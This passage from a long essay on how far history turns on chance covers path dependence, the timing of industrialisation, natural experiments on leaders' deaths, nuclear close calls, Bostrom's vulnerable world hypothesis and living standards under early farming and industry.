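The 37 per cent is much less certain than the 42 per cent, because nobody can count discoveries that never happened. It also depends heavily on *m*. If *m* is 3, people miss only 5 per cent of possible discoveries, and 84 per cent of those they make are multiples. If *m* is 0.05, people miss 95 per cent, and multiples make up about 2.5 per cent of the discoveries they make, as in Clancy's figures for ordinary papers. Models that allow researchers to hear about each other's successes can produce the same pattern of multiples with a different number of misses. A missed discovery may also only be delayed, since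 someone may make it in the next century.

When politics separates scientists, their research diverges. During the First World War, citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share, and the two sides worked on increasingly different topics. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different areas for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

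### Two halves of the world

Kremer compared the pace of progress in the Americas with that in the Old World. The Americas are also the nearest thing to a rerun of civilisation, because people settled them well before anyone farmed anywhere.

Societies in different parts of the world developed many of the same things independently. People in south-west Asia domesticated wheat and barley, people in China domesticated rice and millet, and people in Mexico domesticated maize. Andean farmers grew potatoes, and New Guineans also took up farming separately. Kings, armies and taxes appeared in both hemispheres. Writing began independently in at least Mesopotamia, China and Mexico. The Incas, however, governed about 10 million people without writing and kept their records on knotted cords.

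Other developments happened in only one hemisphere. Nobody in the Americas used wheeled vehicles, although potters in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels. Carts were less useful in Mexico without horses or oxen to pull them, but that cannot be the whole reason, since people can push barrows and pull handcarts. The wheel may have been a hard idea to apply, and people in the Old World may have thought of wheeled transport only once and then copied it.

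Indigenous Americans did not smelt iron before Europeans arrived, though Andean smiths smelted copper and made bronze. They may just have needed more time. In the Old World, almost 4,000 years passed between the first copper smelting and the regular use of iron. Andean smiths had been smelting copper for perhaps 2,500 years when the Spanish arrived.

The two hemispheres are less independent than they seem, because they had the same climate history. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, yet they took up farming only after the last ice age ended, about 11,700 years ago. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger have argued that the ice-age climate was too dry and too changeable for farming, and that the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. If they are right, farming looks very likely in a rerun that starts at the end of the ice age, but less certain in one that starts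 100,000 years ago with different weather.

### Is there a fixed order?

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) argued that technology has one main line of advance, so a society cannot reach steam mills before hand mills, or nuclear power before electricity. As evidence, he noted that different people have made the same discovery independently. He also noted that sudden leaps are rare, since nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from atoms in 1700, and that scientists can often predict roughly what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

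He gave two reasons why inventions should come in a fixed order. An invention has to wait until people have the knowledge it requires, and until their workshops can make it. Watt and Boulton understood their steam engine well but struggled to get a piston that fitted its cylinder. Lilienfeld's transistor had a similar problem. A complicated machine also needs many other industries to supply its parts, and those industries take a long time to grow.

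Both constraints are real, but they fix the order of inventions less strictly than Heilbroner claimed. He thought people had to master the steam mill before they could build hydroelectric plants. A hydroelectric plant needs a water turbine, a generator and accurate metalworking. Building steam engines helped people learn the metalworking, but they could have learned much of it from makers of clocks, guns and scientific instruments.

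A fixed order of invention also does not mean that anyone will follow it. Heilbroner accepted this, writing that some societies invent much more than others and that very little was known about why. Incentives also affect what people do with an invention. French and English manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not catch on in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

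### When early luck lasts

When several designs could do the same job, a small accident can decide which one people use for a long time. This is an example of path dependence, in which early events restrict or favour later options even after their original causes are gone.

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published a model of how this happens. Suppose that drivers buy either petrol or steam cars, one driver at a time and in random order. Half prefer petrol and half prefer steam. A driver's favourite is worth 4 points more to him than the other type. But each car already on the road makes its type worth 1 point more, because there are more garages and spare parts for it.

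At first, everyone buys the type he prefers, so each sale is equally likely to raise or lower petrol's lead by one. Once petrol leads by 5, even drivers who prefer steam buy petrol, and steam never sells another car. With these numbers, one type is certain to win, after an average of 25 sales, but which one depends entirely on luck.

The winner may also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, one technology is worth 10 points to its first user and improves slowly as more people use it, while its rival starts at 4 and improves three times as fast. The rival would overtake after about 30 users, but nobody adopts it because the first technology is worth more at the start.

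The most famous real example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the early 1870s. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining typists on it within ten days.

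Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990. They found that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. In a more careful government study from 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new keyboard as they had on the old one. In other tests, the Dvorak keyboard had an advantage of only a few per cent.

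Liebowitz and Margolis argue convincingly that QWERTY does little harm, but that does not mean it was bound to win. If several layouts are about equally good, a rerun of history could easily have settled on another one, because nobody would have had a strong reason to object. The typewriter itself would still have arrived, since dozens of people were trying to build one.

### Eight runs of the same market

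In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reran a small piece of history. The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, visited an online music market where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

The researchers showed some visitors only the names of the bands and songs, and used this group's downloads as a measure of quality. They assigned the other visitors at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times people in that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and began with no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, showing the songs first in a grid in random order and then in a list with the most popular at the top.

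Popular songs became more popular, and unpopular ones less so, when people could see what others had downloaded. The winners also differed more from world to world. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th for quality, but it came first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only about a 50 per cent chance of reaching the top five in a given world.

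Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. Songs of middling quality had a large range of outcomes.

Luck should matter less for technologies than for songs. It is much easier to tell that a pump has failed to drain a mine than that a song is mediocre, and a mine owner loses money by copying other buyers' bad choice. But early in a technology's life, buyers often cannot tell which design will be best in ten years, so they have good reason to look at what everyone else is buying.

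### Was Britain just lucky?

In 1977 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts asked whether Britain's lead over France needed a special explanation. Even if both countries had a similar chance of making the decisive inventions in cotton spinning, one of them had to be first, and historians would then have found reasons why it was bound to win. We cannot tell from a single result which country had the better odds. Crafts treated the question of why an industrial revolution happened in the eighteenth century at all as a separate one.

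Walt Rostow replied that Britain's success was not a random walk. In 1994, David Landes argued that small accidents do not explain such a big change, since Britain had advantages across much of its economy.

How plausible luck is as an explanation depends largely on how many inventions mattered. If only one mattered and the two countries were equally likely to make it, Britain had a 50 per cent chance. If ten mattered and each was a separate coin toss, Britain had only about a 1 per cent chance of making at least nine of them. The real number of independent chances was between one and ten, because success in one industry helped the next. For example, mechanics who had learned to make parts for cotton mills could make parts for other machines.

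How inventions were used after they appeared is stronger evidence against pure luck. Chance in who invented the spinning jenny cannot explain why France, which soon had a copy, used so few of them. The British also made good use of French ideas. Nicolas Appert worked out how to preserve food in sealed containers, and Potter notes that Peter Durand apparently just patented the process in England. The first machine for making paper in a continuous roll was also French, but engineers in England made it a commercial success.

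Mokyr distinguishes macroinventions, which are rare leaps that are hard to predict, from microinventions, which are the many small improvements that make them profitable. Luck may have had a lot to do with which country produced the macroinventions. Crafts was right that being first proves little, but Britain also had an advantage in microinventions that was too consistent to be an accident, at least by 1760.

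### Models in which takeoff is only a matter of time

In 2001 Charles Jones, whose equation generalised Kremer's, asked whether an industrial revolution was inevitable. He simulated the idea feedback loop from 25,000 BC onward, with birth rates that eventually fell. He also included the share of output that went to inventors, to represent patents and other institutions that reward new ideas.

The loop pushed the simulated economy towards a takeoff, but the date depended heavily on the rewards for inventors. When Jones kept those rewards lower in counterfactual runs, the takeoff came much later. He concluded that inventors' rising share was arguably the most important factor in the transition to modern growth. But there are no records of what inventors earned for most of this period, so Jones chose shares to make the simulation resemble the historical estimates. His result therefore shows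 only that better rewards could have brought the takeoff forward by a long time.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, leave institutions out almost entirely. In their model, people make new goods by modifying an old one or by combining two, three or four of them, as someone combined a glider with a petrol engine to make an aeroplane. If *M* is the number of different goods:

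new goods = *P* × (*α*₁ × *M* + *α*₂ × pairs + *α*₃ × threes + *α*₄ × fours)

"Pairs" is the number of ways to choose two goods from *M*, and so on. *P* measures how easily people come up with useful new goods in general. The *α* (alpha) terms get smaller as combinations include more goods, because larger combinations are less likely to work.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods make 210 sets of four, 20 goods make 4,845, and 100 goods make nearly 4 million. So even if almost every combination is useless, there are eventually many useful ones. The number of goods hardly changes for a very long time and then rises sharply, even though people are tinkering in the same way as before.

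Koppl and colleagues conclude that a takeoff was certain to happen, but that its arrival in England around 1800 was largely accidental. On this view, historians who look for something special about Britain make the mistake Crafts warned about.

The certainty comes from the assumptions that the total number of goods can never fall, that *P* is never zero, and that people never run out of useful combinations. Real societies have lost technologies, and in the simulations by Winters and Charbonneau most societies stalled. The researchers also chose the model's parameters to fit estimates of world output since AD 1, which include early estimates that Clark called fictions. Many other theories would also fit a curve that stays flat and then rises sharply.

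A bigger problem with dismissing institutions is that, as Koppl and colleagues accept, what they call "grabbing" discourages invention. Their examples include officials in medieval China who could seize property in the emperor's name, and a Roman story about an emperor who killed the inventor of unbreakable glass because it might make gold worthless. They treat grabbing as lowering *P*, and reply that even a very low *P* eventually leads to a takeoff.

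But halving *P* roughly doubles the wait. Counting from AD 1, a takeoff that would have come in about 1800 would come in about 3600 instead. Secure property, skilled mechanics and scientific societies can therefore shift the date by centuries, even in a model where takeoff is certain. Koppl and colleagues have a possible explanation of why growth was slow for so long and then fast, but they have not shown that the explanations for Britain's timing are wrong.

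### Booms that faded

Song China (960–1279) had a burst of invention and growth centuries before Britain did. It had printed books, paper money, gunpowder weapons, magnetic compasses and perhaps 100 million people. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated from tax records that it produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, more than Britain made in 1788. Donald Wagner has questioned whether the tax records can support such a precise figure, but the industry was certainly large. A Chinese treatise of 1313 describes a water-powered machine that twisted hemp thread on 32 spindles at once, about 450 years before Hargreaves built his spinning jenny.

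China did not industrialise. Invaders from the north took the Song capital in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest of the country by 1279. War cannot be the full explanation, because China recovered and its population later grew far beyond the Song level. The historian Mark Elvin argued that this growth discouraged investment in machines by making labour cheap and materials scarce.

The Dutch economy boomed from about 1580 to 1670. The Dutch burned peat for heat, sawed timber with windmills and built ships more cheaply than anyone else. Incomes then levelled off for more than a century, although nobody had permanently conquered the country or destroyed its institutions. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such periods "efflorescences" and thinks they were fairly common before 1800. In his view, Britain was unusual because its growth continued.

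These episodes make it hard to believe that every rich, inventive society with good markets will soon industrialise, but they are compatible with one of them eventually doing so. If each boom had an independent 10 per cent chance of turning into lasting growth, nine out of ten would fail on average, yet ten booms would have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The odds may also have improved over time, because later societies inherited what earlier ones had learned. Paper, gunpowder and the compass, for example, were in use in China before they reached Europe, and Europeans had all three long before they had steam engines.

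### Somewhere, eventually, or in Britain, then

Industrialisation is a singleton in Merton's sense, with the same ambiguity as any other. Belgium and France industrialised soon after Britain, but they used British machines and often British mechanics, so nobody can tell how long they would have taken alone. Once one country had industrialised, no other had a reason to start from nothing, just as Hadamard had no reason to carry on with his questions.

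The most likely place for an industrial takeoff depends on the date from which history is rerun. From 1000, Song China would be more likely than England, which was poor and thinly populated. From 1700, Britain seems the most likely, because it had coal, mechanics and a habit of improving other people's inventions. If Britain failed, France would still have a reasonable chance because it had inventors, scientists and a government that wanted industry, though its expensive coal would have been a serious handicap.

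An eventual industrial takeoff somewhere seems likely given the state of the world in 1700, and plausible given its state in 1000. People in several countries were already working on steam, textiles and metals by 1700, and printed books made it hard to lose what they learned. The date of a takeoff is much less certain. A delay of 300 years would be short compared with the 10,000 years since farming began, but about as long as the time from Newcomen's engine to the present.

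## How much has turned on accidents and individual people?

Accidents and individuals seem most likely to matter in politics and war. Other inventors could have replaced Hargreaves, but a country has only one ruler at a time, so nobody else can make the ruler's decisions.

In November 1939 Hitler gave a speech in a Munich beer hall where somebody had hidden a time bomb. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he left early to catch a train, and missed the explosion by 13 minutes. We can't know whether the weather changed the Second World War, because nobody can observe the war without Hitler. The story that it did is no more convincing than the story that another Nazi would have fought the war in much the same way. Thomas Carlyle and Leo Tolstoy already disagreed in the 19th century about whether great men made history or were swept along by it.

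Collecting more stories about leaders does not show how much they matter, because events also affect who is in charge. Coups are less likely when the economy is growing well, and American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom. If growth improves under a new leader, either could have caused the other. A natural experiment avoids this by using cases where chance decides who is in charge, such as when a leader dies of a heart attack or an assassin misses.

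### When a leader dies in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died of illness or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They had enough data on economic growth for 57 of these deaths, and for each one they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

Growth goes up and down all the time, so they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally did in the same countries. Let *J* be the size of the changes around deaths, measured by their variance, divided by the size to expect if leaders make no difference. Let *σ* (sigma) be the usual yearly variation in growth, and *T* the number of years on each side of the death. If each leader's ability is unrelated to the last one's, then the effect of leaders, *θ* (theta), is given by:

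*θ*² = (*J* − 1) × *σ*² / *T*

A leader better for growth than roughly five out of six others adds about 1.5 percentage points a year compared with an average one. This is the value of *θ* when *J* is 1.312, *σ* is 6 percentage points and *T* is 5. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would turn up about 6 per cent of the time on one statistical test and 2 per cent on another.

Economic growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost zero. The effect on growth therefore seems to have depended on who died and who took over, rather than on the death itself.

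The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, *θ* was about 2.1 percentage points, enough to make a country about 50% richer after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. For the 22 democratic leaders, *J* was exactly 1, so growth changed no more than usual. Among autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken could not detect one for the 15 whose countries had parties. They also found no effect in the poorest countries, perhaps because governments were too weak to carry out a leader's wishes. Some of these groups are very small, so the finer distinctions are uncertain.

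China is the best-known example. Its economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent a year after he died in 1976. If Mao had died 20 years earlier, hundreds of millions of people might have escaped poverty sooner. This is only one case, though, and the timing could be a coincidence. The study shows that leaders matter on average, but not how much Mao mattered.

It also doesn't prove that democratic leaders are powerless. The method can detect a leader's influence only if the successor behaves differently. When a prime minister dies, the replacement often comes from the same party and has similar policies, so growth might stay the same even if both had a lot of influence.

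Inflation also changed after autocrats died. There was no persuasive evidence that trade or government spending changed, and no sign that wars became more or less common, although wars are so rare that 57 deaths might be too few to reveal an effect.

### Assassins who missed

Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared successful assassinations of national leaders with failed ones. Assassins tend to strike in times of crisis, so comparing countries where a leader was murdered with peaceful ones would be misleading. In 1976, for example, a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, and killed several bystanders. Whether the grenade killed Amin was much closer to chance than whether someone would throw one at him.

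They searched newspapers for attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found 298. In 251 of these, the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. Guns killed the leader about 30 per cent of the time and explosives 7 per cent, so the comparison between attacks that killed the leader and those that didn't adjusts for the weapon. Before the attacks, countries where the leader died were otherwise similar to those where the leader survived, including in the share that were democracies or at war.

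An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to have become a democracy a year after an assassination attempt on its leader if the attempt succeeded than if it failed. The difference was 19 points after ten years but much smaller after 20. Killing a democratic leader made no difference to whether the country stayed democratic.

The results for war are weaker. A leader's death may have helped to end large wars already under way and made smaller ones worse, but both findings are borderline. It had no detectable effect on whether a new war began. Even so, the First World War might not have happened without the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. He was an heir rather than a ruler, so he is not in the data, and a kind of event that rarely starts wars could still have started that one.

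The 13-point figure also compares successful assassinations of autocrats with failed attempts. About three-quarters of attempts fail, and a dictator who survives may crack down on his opponents. Jones and Olken estimate that failures push countries slightly away from democracy, so an attempt changes little on average. Chance can therefore have a large effect on a country even though attempting an assassination is not a reliable way to change it.

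Both studies measure what happens to one country over a decade or two, so they are weak evidence about the course of a civilisation. China could grow quickly after Mao partly because other countries had already developed the technology it needed, and they would have gone on developing it whoever ruled in Beijing.

### Two nuclear close calls

With nuclear weapons, one person's mistake can affect the whole world. On 1 October 1962, shortly before the Cuban Missile Crisis, four Soviet diesel submarines set off for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the evidence about one of the submarines, B-59.

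On the night of 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, B-59 had to surface because its batteries were flat. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and fired past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

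This version relies heavily on Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines and did not see what happened. Arkhipov saw it, but when he spoke about it in 1997, he avoided mentioning the nuclear torpedo or his own part. He said only that the captain could have dived by instinct, and that after a couple of minutes it became clear that the planes were not firing at the submarine.

Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept unit on board, told a different story. In his account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still underwater and shouted that they would "sink them all". He then talked to Arkhipov and another officer and decided to surface. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order controversial. Savitsky probably came close to using the torpedo, but it is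 unclear how close, and even less clear whether the Americans would have responded with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

The second case was probably less dangerous than its reputation suggests. On 26 September 1983, an alarm in a bunker near Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations were very tense. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, correctly reported that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives the usual account, that Petrov averted a nuclear war.

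But Petrov could not have launched anything. The system sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed this one. The Soviet Union also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. If everyone had believed the alarm, the General Staff would probably have put its forces on higher alert and waited. That would still have been dangerous at such a tense time. Petrov did not know what his superiors would do, and he deserves credit for his judgement.

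Chatham House (2022), a British research institute, notes that experts disagree about which incidents came close to causing nuclear war. How much luck was involved in avoiding one depends on how dangerous those incidents were. If there have been ten incidents and each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten was 90 per cent, but if each had a 20 per cent chance, it was only 11 per cent.

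### Control and luck

Governments often treat the absence of nuclear war as proof that they can manage a crisis. The political scientist Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, considers this overconfidence dangerous. He distinguishes between crises that end safely because the people in charge were in control and those that end safely by luck, when something outside their control, such as an equipment failure or somebody breaking the rules, prevents an explosion.

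On B-59, the blocked stairway was luck in this sense. Arkhipov's judgement is harder to classify. He was in control of himself, and navies appoint experienced officers partly to stay calm. But Kennedy and Khrushchev, who were trying to manage the crisis, had no control over what happened on the tower. The Americans did not know at the time how close the captain had come.

Luck in Pelopidas's sense also differs from chance. Suppose a torpedo had a hidden fault that would have made it fail every time it was fired. Its crew would owe their escape to something they did not control, yet a rerun of history would end the same way.

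A defender of nuclear deterrence could reply that fear was the main reason war was avoided, since both Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to avoid one and made concessions. Pelopidas credits both luck and deterrence in CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, an EU summary of his later research. But deterrence works by making people afraid to start a war, so it is much less effective on a captain who thinks the war has already started.

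Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, adds that research on nuclear weapons suffers from survivorship bias. Scholars can study only cases that ended without nuclear war, and they can easily mistake whatever happened in them for the reason they ended well.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom (2019) makes a similar argument about technology as a whole in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than careful policy.

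Bostrom's main example is nuclear fission. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could have tried to keep the secret, but he would have had to hint at the reason to persuade other physicists to stop their work. Sooner or later someone else would have worked it out. After that, anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done it, and governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal.

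Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The world is exposed because states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve problems together, and a few of the world's billions of people would destroy civilisation if they could. The danger could come from bombs that are easy to make, or from a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false.

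"Luck" is a slightly confusing word for the difficulty of making a nuclear bomb, because the physics of uranium would be the same in every rerun of history. The difficulty was closer to a fortunate condition, like Britain's coal, than to chance. But people were still lucky in the way that a man is lucky if he crosses a field without checking for mines, even if there were never any in it. Nobody knew in 1933 how hard a bomb would be to make, and physicists would have continued their research either way.

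A more serious objection is that the balls affect each other. A vaccine makes a virus less dangerous, and better detectors make it easier to catch someone building a weapon. An invention that would be a black ball today might therefore be a grey one in 50 years. People also have some influence over which balls they draw first and how they use them, and they have sometimes chosen not to build weapons they could have built. The urn leaves out most of this, although Bostrom allows for protective technologies elsewhere.

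Others worry about the measures needed to prevent such a disaster. Bostrom thinks reliable protection against something like easy bombs would need constant surveillance of everyone, and a government with that power could do terrible things with it. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that Bostrom thinks such surveillance is necessary only if a sufficiently bad black ball exists, and that he discusses its dangers too. This is right, but the choice is still difficult because the surveillance might have to be in place before anyone knew whether it was needed.

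Thousands of safe ploughs, watches and cotton mills are weak evidence about the safety of engineered viruses. This weakens the most natural objection, which is that black balls must be rare because people have drawn a very large number of balls without finding one. That record would be good evidence if every draw were alike.

### What 80 safe years can show

We can make this argument more precise for nuclear weapons, because people have lived with the same danger since 1945. If the risk of nuclear war is *r* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The table shows this chance for the past 80 years and the next 80.

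| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 safe years | Chance of a war in the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 98% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The safe record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 or 10 per cent, but much weaker evidence for distinguishing between smaller risks. Eighty safe years are about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as with one of 1 per cent (92 per cent against 45 per cent). Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should now be about 67 per cent confident in the lower one. It would take about 330 safe years for the record to favour the lower risk by 20 to one. Yet the difference between the two matters a great deal, because a yearly risk of 1 per cent makes a war in the next 80 years more likely than not.

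The risk has not been constant either. It was presumably much higher in October 1962 than in an ordinary month, so another approach is to estimate how often crises happen and how likely each one is to end in war. One serious crisis every ten years, each with a 10 per cent chance of war, gives a risk of about 1 per cent a year. Martin Hellman recommends this kind of analysis, which engineers already use for nuclear power plants and spacecraft. He admits that it is harder for crises, because they can be more or less severe in many ways, whereas a cooling pump either works or has failed. The analysis also requires an estimate of the chance that a crisis like B-59's would end in war, which historians cannot agree on.

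### Only survivors can look back

Learning from survival may have a deeper problem, because if a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the safe years. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people will therefore underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing, an effect they called the anthropic shadow.

Suppose 1,000 planets each have intelligent life or its ancestors. Giant asteroids hit 500 of them, and life recovers well enough to produce astronomers on only 50 of those. Astronomers also appear on all 500 planets that were not hit. Of the 550 planets with astronomers, only 50, or about 9 per cent, have a giant crater. Astronomers who estimated the risk of a giant impact from these craters alone would put it at about 9 per cent, but the true risk was 50 per cent. The error would be larger if fewer of the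 planets that were hit recovered.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already tried to get around this problem. They reasoned that if disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could strike. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such natural disasters happen less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this works only if a disaster also ruins places where planets have not formed yet. A passing black hole, for example, would probably have moved on long before a new planet appeared. A planet that formed late would then be no more likely to have been destroyed by a given age than one that formed early, and the Earth's late formation would be very weak evidence about how often such disasters happen.

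Other critics accept that only survivors can look back, but argue that survival can still be evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen, all of whom miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. An example on the other side is a fisherman whose net lets all small fish escape. He learns nothing about how many small fish there are from never catching one.

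For nuclear war, the firing squad seems the better comparison. People already alive in 1945 could have predicted that they were more likely to survive to the present if the yearly risk was low. A nuclear war would also probably leave many survivors, who would know that it had happened. In the planets example, if life had recovered on 400 of the 500 planets that were hit, 44 per cent of the astronomers' planets would have craters, close to the true figure of 50. Even if the critics are wrong and survival is no evidence about the risk, the estimate changes less than one might expect. The 80 safe years would then favour neither a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent nor one of 1 per cent, rather than favouring the lower risk by two to one.

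## Did progress benefit people by design, or because incentives happened to favour them?

A civilisation can grow more powerful while its members live no better than before. This seems to have happened to many early farmers, and again to British workers in the first decades of industry. Since then, lives have mostly become longer and more comfortable as civilisations have grown more powerful. Perhaps this is because rulers and employers came to need healthy, educated people. If so, people were lucky, and that need could end. Or perhaps people got these gains by organising and demanding them.

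### The bones of early farmers

Children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults, so archaeologists use height as a rough guide to health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review of the shift to farming, in which 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas found that people became shorter. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found that growth was stunted after farming arrived, then gradually recovered over 6,000 years. Genes do not fully explain the difference, because among 167 prehistoric Europeans with both DNA and bones available, early farmers were shorter than expected from their genes.

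Farming does not explain all of the decline in height, though. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites and found that in most regions people were already getting shorter before they farmed. In the Levant, men's height fell between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago and held steady once farming was established. In central and northern Europe people later grew taller, which the researchers link to drinking milk.

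Damage to bones is harder to interpret than height. A sick child who dies quickly has no time to develop a lesion, so a scarred skeleton may belong to someone who was strong enough to survive. *Frailty or resilience?* describes this problem, known as the osteological paradox. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025) found in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* that these lesions predict markers of immune function in adults, so the lesions do carry some information about health.

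Farmers could be less healthy and still grow in number. In the central Mediterranean, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, early farmers had smaller bodies while their population grew. One explanation is that women had children at shorter intervals, which left their bodies less energy for growth. Kremer's model similarly predicts that better technology feeds more people without making them richer.

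This may be why farming spread even where it made life worse. Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers. If the two groups fight over it, the farmers will probably win, even if they are shorter and sicker.

### Wages in early industrial Britain

For Britain between about 1790 and 1840, historians have wage records as well as bones, but they still disagree about how much workers gained. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that manual workers' real wages (wages adjusted for prices) nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein replied in 1998 that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. In his figures prices fell less, and he also allowed for unemployment and the number of people each worker had to support. Even Lindert and Williamson found little improvement before about 1820.

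Robert Allen compared Feinstein's wage estimates with output and found that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Much of the difference went to profits. Some workers became much poorer, especially handloom weavers, whose weekly earnings fell by more than half between about 1805 and 1830. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities was about 29 in the 1830s, when it was about 40 in England as a whole.

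England's population roughly doubled over the same 60 years. In the wage equation that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated, doubling the number of workers without changing productivity would lower wages by about 38 per cent. Britain was also at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, which raised taxes and the price of food. Without the new technology, wages might therefore have fallen substantially instead of staying flat. Workers still had to wait about two generations for a clear improvement, while many factory owners became rich.

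### Competition forces the choice

A weaver who disliked power looms could refuse to work one, but he still had to compete with the mills that used them. Allan Dafoe thinks whole societies face the same problem, a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism.

It is one of several determinist ideas that Dafoe described in his 80,000 Hours interview. People can build their politics into things, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. Technology can also have momentum. For example, a city that has spread out to suit cars is very hard to make walkable again. Other writers emphasise unintended consequences, which may push history in no particular direction. None of these ideas explains why capability has grown in societies all over the world. Dafoe argues that a new technology merely opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition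 that forces us through".

The theory works in layers. A village can choose its own tools and customs, but maintaining them takes resources that other groups also want. A custom that makes the village poorer or weaker may last for centuries if the neighbours are peaceful, but disappear if they are hostile. Dafoe places the environment in a layer above military and economic competition, because a society can defeat all its rivals and still ruin its own land.

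Actual defeats can be rare because people try to foresee them. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash a plane to find a bad one. Similarly, a government may buy new guns after imagining a war that never comes. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test, because a minister who says that the country must modernise or perish may be responding to a real threat or may just admire modern armies.

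Competition between groups favours whatever helps a group to win or grow, whether or not it improves human welfare. That might be public schools in one century and forced labour in another.

### Japan after 1853

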